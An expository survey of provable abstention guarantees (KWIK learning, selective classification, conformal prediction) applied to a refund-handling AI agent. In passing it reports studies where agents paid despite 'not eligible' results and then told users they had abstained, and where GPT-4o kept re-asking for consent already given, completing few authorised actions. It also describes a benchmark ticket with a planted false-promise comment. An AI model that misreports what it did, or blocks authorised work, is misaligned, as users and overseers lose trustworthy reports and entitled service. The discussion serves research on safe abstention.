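# Provable abstention guarantees and whether AI agents can be trained to honor them

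## What an abstention guarantee promises

An abstention guarantee is a proved limit on how often a system that may decline to answer will be wrong when it does answer. Abstaining can mean saying "I don't know", asking a question, stopping, or handing the case to a person. The idea is much older than language models. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, trace it to papers by Chow from 1957 and 1970 on classifiers with a reject option. The idea matters more now because language models give fluent wrong answers and companies run them as agents, which call software tools and so change things outside the conversation.

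Take an agent that handles refund requests for an online shop. It can pay the refund, deny it, ask the customer a question, or pass the case to a member of staff. Paying and denying both count as answers, since either can be the wrong decision. Asking and passing on are abstentions. Paying is also a commit action, meaning a tool call that changes the world outside the model, and the shop may never get the money back. The agent's written rules resemble those in *trajectory-judge* (2026), a study of how well language models grade such agents: verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy for that item, confirm eligibility before moving money, and refund exactly the authorised amount. (That agent escalates every ineligible request, whereas this one may also deny it.)

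The refund tasks in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) include traps such as two customer accounts that look alike, a goodwill credit that no connected tool can issue, and a ticket with a planted comment in which the customer says a staff member has already promised a full refund.

Suppose an agent receives 1,000 requests. It decides 800 itself, gets 24 of those wrong, and asks about or hands over the other 200. Its answer rate is 80%. (This is called "coverage" in selective classification, but that word has a different meaning in conformal prediction.) Its selective risk, the error rate among the requests it decided, is 24 out of 800, or 3%. Its joint error rate, the chance that it decides an incoming request and gets it wrong, is 24 out of 1,000, or 2.4%. The joint error rate equals the answer rate times the selective risk.

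The agent decides when its confidence score reaches a threshold and abstains otherwise. The score could be the share of ten attempts at the same request that reach the same decision, so nine matching attempts give 0.9. The shop sets the threshold using a calibration set, such as 2,000 past requests that staff have labelled with the right decision and that played no part in training.

### Five blanks to fill in

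A complete abstention guarantee has five parts: which error it limits, to what rate, over which source of chance, under which assumptions, and how much abstention it permits. A claim that omits any of these can be nearly worthless even if it is true. For the refund agent, a complete guarantee might be that at most 3% of the decisions it makes will be wrong, with 95% confidence over the draw of the calibration cases, provided that new requests come from the same source as the old ones. The guarantee would also require the agent to decide at least 70% of requests itself.

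It matters which error rate the guarantee limits. Suppose the shop sets a risk budget, the largest error rate it will allow, of 2% and applies it to the joint error rate. An agent that decides only 20 of the 1,000 requests can get all 20 wrong and stay within budget. In *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions*, Li (2026) proves that, in general, a system that acts on no more than the budgeted share of inputs can be wrong every time it acts and still meet the budget. The shop's monthly losses follow the joint rate, but a customer who has just received a decision cares about selective risk, the error rate among decided requests. Li points out that the standard conformal bound directly limits only the joint rate.

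People most often overlook what the probability in a guarantee is taken over. If a thousand shops each calibrate a refund agent on their own past cases, one kind of guarantee limits the error averaged over all the shops, so a shop with an unrepresentative batch of cases may do much worse than the stated rate. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) raises this objection to the best-known conformal guarantee, because a hospital has only one calibration set and an "unlucky" draw can leave it poorly protected. The other kind of guarantee sets both a target error rate and a limit on the probability of missing it. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) requires the probability that the selective risk exceeds its target to be less than δ, where the probability is over the draw of the labelled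 sample. With δ at 5%, fewer than about 50 of the thousand shops should end up with a threshold that misses the target. This second guarantee is more useful to a single shop, but it usually requires a stricter threshold.

Exchangeability, one of two assumptions that recur in this literature, means that the calibration cases and the new case could come in any order without changing their joint probability. A shuffled pile of last autumn's requests meets this assumption, but putting a January request on top probably breaks it, because January brings unwanted gifts and missing receipts. This failure is easy to produce in experiments. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calibrated thresholds on one dataset and used them on another where the model's ordinary error rate was above the target. The error rate with those thresholds exceeded the target in 14 of 16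 such transfers.

Realizability, the other common assumption, means that the true rule is among the hypotheses the learner considers. If the learner considers every rule based on item type and days since delivery, the refund problem is realizable as long as the shop decides on those two facts alone. If staff also turn away customers who return too much, the true rule is not among those hypotheses, and a proof that relies on realizability no longer applies.

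The last blank is how much the system may abstain. A refund agent that hands every case to staff never makes a wrong decision and therefore meets any error limit. El-Yaniv and Wiener call zero risk "trivially achieved" by rejecting everything, so they define a positive result as an upper bound on risk together with a lower bound on the answer rate. The problem also occurred in practice when Li was building a system to sort security alerts, and one trained classifier met its error target without automating any alerts. Retraining did not reproduce this result, but the error bound does not rule it out. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026), an evaluation of agents that pay, edit and delete, calls an agent "broken", not safe, if it blocks every hazardous action by refusing everything.

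A limit on the joint error rate guarantees more when it is paired with a minimum answer rate. Suppose the joint error rate is at most 2% and the answer rate is at least 70%. Selective risk is the joint error rate divided by the answer rate, so it is at most 2/70, or about 2.9%. The share of all requests that the agent decides correctly is the answer rate minus the joint error rate, so it is at least 68%. Li's certificate combines these two kinds of bound, but they involve different sources of randomness. The error limit is an average over calibration sets, while the minimum answer rate is a confidence bound for the particular threshold in use.

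There is also a minimum abstention rate that no method can avoid. Suppose the refund agent would be wrong on 20% of requests if it decided all of them, and the shop wants a selective risk of 3%. Kotte shows that even if every request the agent passes on is one it would have got wrong, it must abstain on at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of requests, where μ is the error rate without abstention and α is the target. Here that is 0.17/0.97, or about 17.5%. The agent described above hands over 20%, so to meet the target it would need 176 of those 200 cases to be ones it would have got wrong, which would take a very good confidence score. In Kotte's data, a 72-billion-parameter model with a 24% error rate at picking out names in text had to abstain on at least 15.6% of inputs to reach a 10% target. A 3-billion-parameter model with a 42% error rate had to abstain on at least 35.6%.

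Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, distinguish methods that fix the risk and maximise the answer rate from methods that fix the answer rate and minimise the risk. Fixing the risk at zero can reduce the answer rate to zero. For linear classifiers, El-Yaniv and Wiener give a distribution of inputs on which any learner that ensures zero error has to reject everything.

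Three bodies of theory define the guarantee differently. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) introduced KWIK learning, which forbids wrong answers and limits how often the learner may say "I don't know". Selective classification abstains when a confidence score falls below a threshold. Conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) set out in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, returns a set of candidate answers, and a system can act when the set holds only one. In conformal prediction, coverage is the chance that the set contains the true answer.

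| | KWIK learning | Selective classification (calibrated threshold) | Conformal prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error limited | any answer off by more than ε | selective risk | true answer missing from the set |
| Rate | none in a whole run, except with probability δ | a target the user picks | α |
| Source of chance | noise in the feedback; an adversary may pick the inputs | draw of the labelled sample | draw of the calibration cases and the new case together |
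| Assumption | realizability | independent draws from one distribution | exchangeability |
| Abstention permitted | a fixed number of times | no limit proved | no limit proved; sets may be very large |

### Three reasons to decline

The refund agent may have good reason to hold back in several different situations. It may not know the answer, as when it has the order, the policy and a photo of a cracked vase but can't tell whether the policy covers the crack. The task may be underspecified because the customer's name matches two accounts, impossible because no tool can issue the requested credit, or beyond the agent's authority because the refund is above its limit and nobody has approved it. A more capable model would be no better able to complete the task in these three cases. Finally, the agent should refuse some tasks it is able to do, such as following the shop's instructions to assure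 customers that a denied refund is "with Finance" when nobody has sent it there.

*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention in language models, similarly distinguishes between the query, the model's knowledge and human values. The title of *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) refers to the last of these distinctions. Its "should not" corresponds to refusal, which means declining a request because it is harmful or forbidden.

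All three formal theories are about not knowing the right answer, which they assume exists for each input. Within that kind of uncertainty, Lenders and colleagues separate ambiguous inputs, where mistakes are likely, from novel ones, which look unlike the training data. A refund request for a type of product the shop began selling last week is novel, and the usual calibration argument doesn't cover it because the calibration set could not have included such a case.

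The theories cover underspecified and impossible tasks only if the people who label the calibration cases mark any attempt at them as an error. The theorem then applies, but the confidence score may be of little help in identifying such tasks. Wagner (2026) tested this on five models of 2 to 14 billion parameters in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*. Readouts trained on a model's confidence in its answer distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.67, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On real user questions that rest on a false premise, the range was 0.50 to 0.58. A customer who writes "as your colleague already agreed" when no colleague has is supplying a false premise of this kind.

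Wagner addresses this by giving each failure its own risk budget and threshold. On the 8-billion-parameter model, this method met both budgets and kept 75% of the correct answers, compared with 31% for a single confidence threshold. The budget for wrong answers was a generous 50%, because these small models answered fewer than half of the answerable questions correctly. The result therefore supports treating the two failures separately more than it shows a usable level of safety.

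None of the three theories addresses refusing forbidden requests, since a forbidden request can have an answer that is correct in every detail. Law and company policy determine what is forbidden, and people who want a forbidden thing will reword the request until it passes, which is hard to reconcile with exchangeability. KWIK learning tolerates inputs chosen by an adversary, but only if the learner's hypotheses include the true rule.

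### Theorem, guard and trained disposition

"The refund agent abstains reliably" can be a claim about a theorem, a guard or the model's training, and each claim requires a different kind of evidence.

A theorem covers a procedure. If calibration cases are collected and the threshold is set as the procedure specifies, the error rate will stay under the limit. The theorem assumes nothing about the model. Angelopoulos and colleagues stress that conformal coverage holds even if the model fits the data extremely poorly. A bad model produces oversized prediction sets, so an agent that acts only on single answers will constantly abstain.

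A guard is a component outside the model that lets an action through or blocks it. For the refund agent, a guard on the payment tool might block any payment with a confidence score below 0.9 or without a verified customer. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian prefer guards to instructions in the prompt because a guard checks every tool call, whatever the model has just read. They compared the two in 144 simulated scenarios from personnel and server work, with seven models up to the generation of Claude Opus 4.6. With the guard, the agents blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions and completed 75% to 92% of authorised ones. With instructions alone, GPT-4o went from completing 79.2% of authorised actions to 4.2%, because it kept asking for consent the user had already given. (There were only 24 authorised scenarios, so each one moves the figure by about four points.) One of the guard's checks was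 itself a language model that judged whether the user had given consent, so the check always ran but could still be wrong.

Guards made of pure logic have the same gap. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) describes the system Agent-C, which turns rules about the order of actions into logical constraints and reached perfect conformance on retail and airline benchmarks. An agent can follow the rule "check eligibility before paying" perfectly and still get the eligibility decision wrong. Similarly, a guard can enforce a threshold of 0.9, but only the theorem and its assumptions can support the claim that this threshold keeps wrong refunds under 3%.

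Trained abstention is a learned tendency to ask or hand over without any outside mechanism forcing the model to do so. Such tendencies can be strong and fairly durable. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), safety training shifted agents' behaviour sharply, and 84% of the gain survived a second round of training for helpfulness. However, the paper also cites earlier findings that a small number of adversarial training examples can undo safety training. The 84% figure is also an average over one set of simulated tasks, so it doesn't guarantee how an agent will handle next month's refunds.

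Failures of the tendency to abstain can also be hard to see. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents abstain when they should, recorded 115 runs in which the agent acted and then told the user it had abstained. In tasks where the reason to stop appeared only during the run, 74% of failures came after the agent had received that reason in a tool result. A refund agent that failed this way would read "not eligible", pay anyway, and perhaps report that it had withheld the payment.

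Training an agent to abstain does not by itself give it a provable error limit, but a shop can combine training with a guarantee. Since the theorem holds for any model, the shop can put a well-trained agent behind a calibrated guard, and better training then raises the answer rate under the same error limit. That limit no longer holds if the shop removes the guard. To establish a limit for the trained disposition itself, someone would have to freeze the model, treat its choices to ask or hand over as the selection rule, and count its errors on fresh labelled cases. Geifman and El-Yaniv rely on a bound that suits this test because it works for any fixed classifier tested on an independent sample. Such a bound stops applying when the shop retrains the model or the mix of requests changes. It also covers only single decisions, while a refund agent may take a dozen actions on one ticket, each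 of which affects what it sees next.

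## KWIK learning and the price of never being wrong

Many proofs about learning assume that cases arrive at random, but that assumption fails when an agent's actions affect what it sees next. Li and colleagues designed KWIK learning to address this problem in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by acting. Their opening example is a program that repeatedly crosses a small road network and learns what a road costs only by taking it. On its first trip it takes the middle of three routes and fits an ordinary regression to the costs it observed. The regression estimates a cost of 13 for the middle route and 14 for each of the others, so the program stays on the middle route forever, even though the top route costs only 12. A program that tracked which costs it could deduce from its data would have tried the top route, because it had no information about some of those roads.

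### The protocol

A KWIK run is a game between a learner and an environment. Both know the hypothesis class (the set of rules the learner considers) and two numbers, ε and δ. The environment secretly picks the true rule from the class, and its choice may be adversarial. Each round then goes as follows.

1. The environment picks an input, again as unhelpfully as it likes, and shows it to the learner.
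2. The learner either predicts the output or says "I don't know".
3. A prediction must be within ε of the true output. A single miss makes the whole run a failure.
4. After an "I don't know", the learner sees a label for that input. The label can be exact or noisy. If the true output is a 30% chance of rain, for example, the label is only "rain" or "no rain".

The probability of a failed run must be at most δ, and the number of "I don't know"s in a run must stay under a bound that depends on ε, δ and the class. Ideally this bound is polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the parameters that describe the class.

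### Three classes that a KWIK learner can handle

The simplest general method is enumeration, which works for any finite class with exact labels. The learner keeps a list of every hypothesis that fits the labels so far. If they all agree on a new input, it gives their common answer. If any two disagree, it abstains, sees the label and crosses off every hypothesis that predicted a different one. Each abstention removes at least one hypothesis, so the learner abstains at most |H| − 1 times for a class of size |H|.

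Li and colleagues illustrate this with a bar. One patron, the instigator, starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another patron, the peacemaker, is there too. The learner is told who is in the bar and has to predict whether a fight will break out. With 10 patrons there are 10 × 9 = 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so the learner abstains at most 89 times. A learner that only memorised outcomes might need to abstain once for each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible groups of patrons.

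Suppose Ann, Bob and Cal are in the bar on the first night. A fight follows under 21 of the 90 pairs, those with the instigator among these three and the peacemaker among the other seven. The hypotheses disagree, so the learner abstains. A fight breaks out, and 21 pairs remain. If only Dan and Eve come in the next night, all 21 pairs imply a quiet evening, and the learner can predict one without knowing who the instigator or the peacemaker is. (The limit of 89 is also loose, because the first label removes at least nine pairs whichever group turns up.)

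Some infinite classes are learnable too, such as weighted sums of d features with unknown weights, provided the labels are exact. In the road example, suppose a road with features [1, 1, 1] costs 3 and one with features [1, 0, 0] costs 1. A road with features [0, 1, 1] must then cost 2 whatever the weights are, because its features are the difference between the other two. The learner abstains on [0, 0, 1] because it is not a linear combination of the feature vectors seen so far. Each abstention adds an input that is linearly independent of the earlier ones, and a d-dimensional space can contain at most d such inputs, so the learner abstains at most d times.

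Coin learning shows the effect of noise. The learner has to state a coin's probability of heads to within ε, and it sees one toss each time it abstains. Hoeffding's inequality shows that (1/2ε²) ln(2/δ) tosses are enough, where δ is the allowed probability of failure. With ε and δ both at 0.05, that is 200 × ln 40, or 738 abstentions. Reducing ε to 0.01 raises the number to 18,445, while reducing δ tenfold to 0.005 raises it only to 1,199.

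These learners can also be combined into larger ones. A shop might want to know how likely a returned item is to be faulty for each of 50 product types. Li and colleagues' rule for combining learners runs one coin learner per type and gives each a fiftieth of the permitted failure probability. At the same ε and δ, this takes 1,521 abstentions per type, or about 76,000 in total.

### Why the inputs can come from anywhere

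None of these arguments depends on how the inputs are chosen or by whom, because the learner checks each input as it comes. If every surviving hypothesis gives the same answer and the true rule is one of them, that answer is right. The arguments involve chance only when the labels are noisy.

Two older models of learning each offer part of this. In PAC learning ("probably approximately correct"), the learner gets a batch of labelled inputs and must then be accurate on new ones from the same fixed distribution. In the mistake-bound model, an adversary picks the inputs, but the learner has to answer every time, and the theory limits only the total number of mistakes, not when they happen. KWIK forbids mistakes and still lets an adversary pick the inputs. For the refund agent, this would remove the worry about January returns and about customers who keep rewording a request until it goes through.

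### What the guarantee costs

The accuracy guarantee holds only if the true rule is in the hypothesis class. Suppose that Dan, in the bar example, is a second instigator, which none of the 90 hypotheses allows for. After the first night, the learner's 21 surviving pairs all imply that Dan and Eve will have a quiet evening, so it predicts no fight. A fight breaks out, but the learner doesn't find out, because the protocol supplies a label only after an "I don't know". Li and colleagues require the limit on abstentions to hold even when the true rule is outside the class, but they cannot require the same of accuracy. A learner with the wrong class will therefore abstain no more often than the limit allows, and may keep giving wrong answers.

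The guarantee can fail even when the class is almost right. Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, study true rules that differ from some hypothesis on at most l inputs. They show that for some classes, even with only one hypothesis, no learner limited to fewer than l mistakes has a finite limit on its abstentions. For example, suppose l = 1 and the shop's written policy is correct except for one unknown case. Any new request could be that case, so a learner that must never be wrong has to abstain on every request it has not seen before.

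Every abstention also takes someone's time. Arbital's *Active learning for opaque, powerful predictors*, an early statement of the problem from AI alignment research, describes a system that answers 100,000 questions a day while a person has time to answer only one. Even one unacceptable answer from the system makes the day go badly. At one label a day, the 738 tosses for a single coin would take about two years.

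For weighted sums of d features, noisy labels raise the limit from d abstentions to roughly d³/ε⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors. With three features and an ε of 0.05, the limit goes from 3 to something on the order of 4 million. Much of the increase may come from facing an adversary who reacts to the learner. Balsubramani (2015), in *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification*, cites a bound of about d/ε² for an adversary who has to choose the inputs in advance, which is on the order of 1,200 in this example.

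Even without noise, a KWIK learner cannot learn some simple classes efficiently. Suppose a refund is due only when every condition on an unknown list holds, and the list is drawn from n possible conditions. A learner that may make mistakes can answer "no refund" whenever it is unsure, and will learn the list after at most n + 1 mistakes. A KWIK learner cannot guess, and Li and colleagues show that it may have to abstain on the order of 2^(n/2) times to collect the negative examples it needs. With 40 conditions, that is about a million abstentions, compared with at most 41 mistakes for the learner that can guess.

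Conversely, any KWIK learner becomes a mistake-bound learner with the same limit if it guesses whenever it would have abstained.

### Allowing a few mistakes

*Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) examines how far the number of abstentions falls if the learner may be wrong k times. One of its examples amounts to finding the single valid code among 1,024. A learner allowed one mistake never has to abstain, because it can answer "invalid" until it is wrong, and then it knows the code. Without that allowance, it might have to abstain 1,023 times.

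The general method takes a vote among the surviving hypotheses. Suppose there are a million hypotheses and the learner may make one mistake. If fewer than 1,000 hypotheses are in the minority, the learner gives the majority's answer. If that answer is wrong, fewer than 1,000 hypotheses remain, and enumeration finishes with fewer than 1,000 abstentions. If the minority has 1,000 or more hypotheses, the learner abstains and then sees the correct label, which rules out at least 1,000 hypotheses. This can happen at most 1,000 times, so the total is at most 2,000 abstentions. Adjusting the threshold along the way lowers the limit to √(2|H|), or about 1,414. If the learner may make k mistakes, the limit is (k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1)).

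| Mistakes allowed | Most abstentions needed, for a million hypotheses |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | about 1,414 |
| 2 | 300 |
| 5 | 60 |
| 20 | 0 |

The last row is a plain majority vote, in which each mistake at least halves the number of remaining hypotheses. These figures depend on more feedback than KWIK provides, because the learner sees the correct label after every round, including those it answers. A shop may not get that feedback, since it may never find out whether it should have paid a refund.

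The voting method also has to go through every hypothesis, which is too slow for large classes, but Sayedi and colleagues give fast methods for some of them. One method learns a rule that flags a request if it shows any of certain warning signs, when the learner doesn't know which of n signs count. If a request shows exactly one sign the learner is unsure about, the learner abstains, and the label settles that sign. If a request shows two or more, the learner flags it. If the flag is wrong, all of those signs are harmless, so one mistake settles at least two signs. The learner makes at most n/2 mistakes, and each mistake lowers the limit on its abstentions by two. An ordinary mistake-bound learner may be wrong n times, so this method is better in the worst case whenever an abstention is less harmful than a mistake.

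A count of hypotheses is a crude measure of difficulty, and Zhang and Chaudhuri replace it with an exact one. Their extended Littlestone dimension, for a class and an allowance of k mistakes, is the largest number of rounds in which an adversary can force the learner either to abstain or to be wrong. They also give a method that never exceeds this number, and no deterministic learner can do better. (The ordinary Littlestone dimension counts the mistakes an adversary can force when the learner has to answer every time.)

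Suppose the refund agent knows that the shop has a deadline for returns but not which of 365 possible days it is. The extended dimension is 364 with no mistakes allowed, 26 with one, and 12 with two. A learner that could choose which cases to ask about would need only nine questions, since each could halve the range. But the refund agent has to take requests as they come, and an adversary can send them in an order that rules out one day at a time.

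### Mostly ordinary inputs, with some from an adversary

Assuming that an adversary controls every input is too pessimistic for most uses. If the deadline could fall at any instant, the adversary could prolong the game forever, even though the rule is about as simple as a rule can be. But assuming random inputs is too optimistic for a shop that attracts fraud. In *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) study a mixture in which ordinary inputs arrive at random and an adversary inserts as many others as it likes. The learner is penalized for every wrong answer and for every abstention on an ordinary input. Abstaining on an inserted input carries no penalty, but the learner isn't told which inputs were inserted.

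How hard a class is to learn then depends on its VC dimension, d, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible combination. Deadlines have a VC dimension of 1, because no deadline accepts a return on day 20 and rejects one on day 10. Goel and colleagues keep the total penalty over T rounds on the order of d² log T if the learner knows the distribution of ordinary inputs. If the distribution is unknown, they achieve about √T, but only for a few kinds of class, including those with a VC dimension of 1.

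Two papers from 2026 largely settle the question. In *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, Yu and Blanchard (2026) gave the first method that works for every class of finite VC dimension when the distribution is unknown. Its combined error grows roughly as T^(3/4), and it requires the adversary to fix the insertions in advance, as does the best later result. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026) later found the best possible rates in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*.

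When the learner knows the distribution, the method keeps a score that measures how much remains undecided among the surviving hypotheses. It abstains on an input if either label would leave more than three quarters of the score. Otherwise it predicts the label that would leave more, so a mistake removes at least a quarter. Because the score cannot fall below 1, the number of mistakes is limited. Abstentions on ordinary inputs are rare because few such inputs would leave the score high under both labels. For d = 10 and a million rounds, the theorem guarantees at most 480 mistakes and at most two expected abstentions on ordinary inputs.

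The guarantees are much weaker when the learner doesn't know the distribution. It can have on the order of T^α mistakes and dT^(1−α) abstentions on ordinary inputs, for any α from 0 up to (but not including) 1, and Blanchard and colleagues prove that no method improves on this trade-off in general. In their proof, the adversary prepares many blocks of risky inputs that all look alike, and only one block, chosen at random, is ordinary. The learner can't tell which block is the ordinary one, so it has to risk mistakes in all of them or accept abstentions in the ordinary one. With the same d and T, and settings that balance mistakes against abstentions, the proved limit on mistakes is about 21,500. A shop with years of past requests may have a fair picture of its ordinary customers, which helps a great deal here, though undetected fraud in those records would distort it.

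All these results assume that the true rule is in the class and that even inserted inputs get correct labels. If the adversary can adapt its insertions to the learner's behaviour and the distribution is unknown, the strong guarantees cover only classes with extra structure, such as linear classifiers.

### Does any of this carry over to language models?

Alignment researchers took an interest in KWIK well before language models became agents. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) wanted guarantees that a system would make no significant mistakes after a certain period, and they cited KWIK as a precedent. They retold a parable about a neural network trained to distinguish American tanks from Soviet ones. All the Soviet tanks in its training photos stood in sunshine, so it learned to detect brightness. A KWIK learner with both "tank type"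 and "brightness" among its hypotheses would abstain when it saw an American tank on a sunny day. Taylor and colleagues thought conformal prediction was too weak for this purpose, because a set that contains the truth 95% of the time gives too little protection when one error could be disastrous.

Taylor and colleagues worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose 2017 talk *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* argues that "the actual universe won't be in your hypothesis class", because a learner's hypotheses have to fit inside the learner. The talk proposes a weaker assumption, that the learner's prior may be wrong but gives every rule at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the correct prior would give it. Early results were encouraging for some kinds of prediction. Taylor and colleagues also considered a version of KWIK that tolerates some error in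 the hypothesis class, but even for linear rules, the number of labels it needs can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. They left neural networks as an open problem.

Enumeration is impractical for a language model. If the hypotheses are the possible settings of the model's weights, a model with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each has up to 2 to the power of 128 billion of them. The list of survivors would be too long to store, and a limit of |H| − 1 abstentions is too large to be useful. Allowing mistakes doesn't help much, because the limit for a plain majority vote would still be 128 billion mistakes. Shortcuts exist for some classes. Balsubramani describes one for linear classifiers, which estimates the vote by drawing survivors at random instead of storing the whole list. It relies on the survivors forming a convex region, and the weight settings that fit a neural network's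 data generally don't form one.

Even a complete list of hypotheses might not include the true one. The proof behind a KWIK learner's unanimity rule requires agreement among all surviving hypotheses, including the true one. Acting only when ten models give the same answer resembles this rule, but ten models are only a small sample. If they all learned the same misreading of returns policies from similar training data, they will agree on the wrong answer. Perfect selective classification is based on the same unanimity rule, applied to a fixed batch of training data, and faces the same difficulty.

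KWIK is more promising for a small, explicit part of an agent's work. The language model could read the ticket and extract the number of days since delivery. A separate learner with 365 candidate deadlines could then act as a guard, approving the date, rejecting it or asking staff. Its guarantee would hold if the shop applies a single deadline. It would cover the deadline rule but not the reading of the ticket, so the guard could still approve or reject wrongly if the model extracted the wrong number of days.

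An agent may also have to stop at a bad moment, such as halfway through a transaction. *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors*, an early alignment post on KWIK-style methods, suggests searching for questions on which the predictors will disagree and asking a person about them in advance. The post recommends keeping this search weak, because a powerful one could let bad predictors show the person highly optimised questions.

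Gangrade, Kag and colleagues (2021), in *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback*, object that KWIK treats abstention as temporary, something the learner does while it is learning and eventually stops doing. The refund agent must keep abstaining in some cases, because it will never be able to issue a credit that no tool provides, and some damage claims will always need a person to look at the photo. Gangrade and colleagues therefore let the hypotheses abstain, and compare the learner with the hypothesis that abstains least among those that make no mistakes over the whole run. The learner sees the correct label only after it abstains, which suits a shop whose staff work out the right decision only for the cases they receive.

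The learner discards any hypothesis it has seen make a mistake. When the remaining hypotheses disagree, it abstains at random at a fixed rate to obtain labels, and otherwise gives an answer that at least one of them supports. Over T requests, this keeps mistakes to the order of T^μ and abstentions beyond the comparison hypothesis to about T^(1−μ), where the user picks μ. No method can improve on both rates, but the constants are large. With 100 hypotheses, a million requests and a 1% rate of random abstention, the limit on mistakes at 95% confidence is about 746,000, which is close to no guarantee. A 10% rate lowers the limit to about 75,000 but allows up to roughly 100,000 extra abstentions.

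## Selective classification and how to set its threshold

The limits in KWIK-style learning are large because an adversary may choose the inputs. Selective classification assumes that past and future cases are drawn independently from one distribution, so a few hundred labelled cases can support a useful limit. It usually starts with a finished model and only selects which of its answers to let through.

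### Chow's rule and the risk curve

Suppose a wrong refund decision costs the shop $40 on average, handing a request to staff costs $4, and a correct decision costs nothing. If the agent's chance of error on a request is r, then:

- deciding costs 40r on average, and handing over costs 4
- deciding is cheaper when 40r < 4, which means r < 10%

Chow's rule, set out in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), is to answer when the chance of error is below the loss from abstaining divided by the loss from an error. No other rule has a lower average loss, because this one takes the option with the lower expected loss on every request.

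A shop that can't put a price on its errors can instead cap selective risk and maximise the answer rate, or set a minimum answer rate and minimise selective risk. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that the best rule has the same form in both cases as it does when errors have a price. The rule answers when the chance of error is below a threshold, abstains when it is above, and may have to choose at random when it is exactly at the threshold.

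To write the two rates as formulas, let g(x) be 1 if the agent decides request x and 0 if it abstains, and let ℓ(x) be 1 if its decision is wrong and 0 if it is right. With E for the average over incoming requests:

answer rate = E[g(x)]

selective risk = E[ℓ(x) g(x)] / E[g(x)]

Loosening the threshold raises the answer rate and usually raises selective risk. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against the answer rate. Here is a three-point curve for a shop with three kinds of request.

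| Request | Share of requests | Chance of error | Answer rate if the agent decides this kind and those above | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unopened item | 60% | 1% | 60% | 1% |
| Opened item | 20% | 5% | 80% | 2% |
| Damage claim | 20% | 30% | 100% | 7.6% |

Chow's rule with a 10% threshold stops at the second row. A shop that instead caps selective risk at 3% can also let the agent decide about 15% of the damage claims, picked at random, because the low error rate on easy requests keeps the average within the cap. This raises the answer rate to 83%, but the customers whose damage claims the agent decides face a 30% chance of a wrong decision, even though the system meets its 3% cap.

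Researchers often compare confidence scores by the area under this curve. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that this area gives too much weight to errors made with high confidence. At low answer rates, such an error is one of only a few answers, so it sharply raises the selective risk. If there is one error among 1,000 requests, moving it from the middle of the confidence ranking to the top multiplies its contribution to the area by about eleven. Traub and colleagues plot the joint error rate instead, and the same move only doubles the error's contribution to the area under that curve. The change substantially altered the ranking of 13 confidence scores on five of six datasets.

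Chow's rule requires the true chance of error on each request. A shop that knew these chances could calculate its error rate without labels. For example, letting the agent decide opened items adds 20% of requests at a 5% chance of error, which raises the joint error rate by one percentage point. But a model supplies only estimates, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimates contain errors. The methods below don't require accurate estimates.

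### Answering only where every surviving hypothesis agrees

El-Yaniv and Wiener's perfect selective classification relies on realizability, the assumption that the true rule is among the hypotheses considered, instead of on probabilities. It applies the KWIK learner's unanimity rule to a fixed set of m training cases and answers only where all the hypotheses that fit those cases agree. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that no other method that guarantees zero error can answer more often. If a method answered where two of these hypotheses disagree, the one it contradicted might be the true rule.

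For a finite class H, the answer rate is at least

1 − (|H| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

with probability 1 − δ. With 365 possible deadlines, 2,000 past requests and 95% confidence, that is 87%. The bound worsens in proportion to the number of hypotheses, whereas the usual bounds for learners that always answer grow only with its logarithm. El-Yaniv and Wiener show that for some classes nothing much better is possible. Deadlines are an easier class, because the learner abstains only between the latest return it has seen accepted and the earliest it has seen rejected. A direct calculation for that gap gives an answer rate of at least 99.6%.

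With infinitely many hypotheses, the answer rate can fall to zero. In El-Yaniv and Wiener's example, the inputs lie on two arcs that bulge towards each other, and the true rule is a straight line between them. However many training points the learner has, the arc bulges out a little between any two neighbouring points, and some line that fits all the training data cuts off part of that bulge. The lines that fit the data therefore agree on the training points and almost nowhere else on the arcs, so the learner has to abstain on essentially every new input.

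This arrangement is contrived. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that if the inputs come from a finite mixture of bell-shaped (Gaussian) clusters, the same method's answer rate approaches 100% as the training set grows. The method is also practical for linear classifiers, because the learner doesn't have to list the survivors. It adds the new input to the training data with one label, then with the other, and checks each time whether a line can still separate the two classes. If it can both times, the survivors disagree and the learner abstains.

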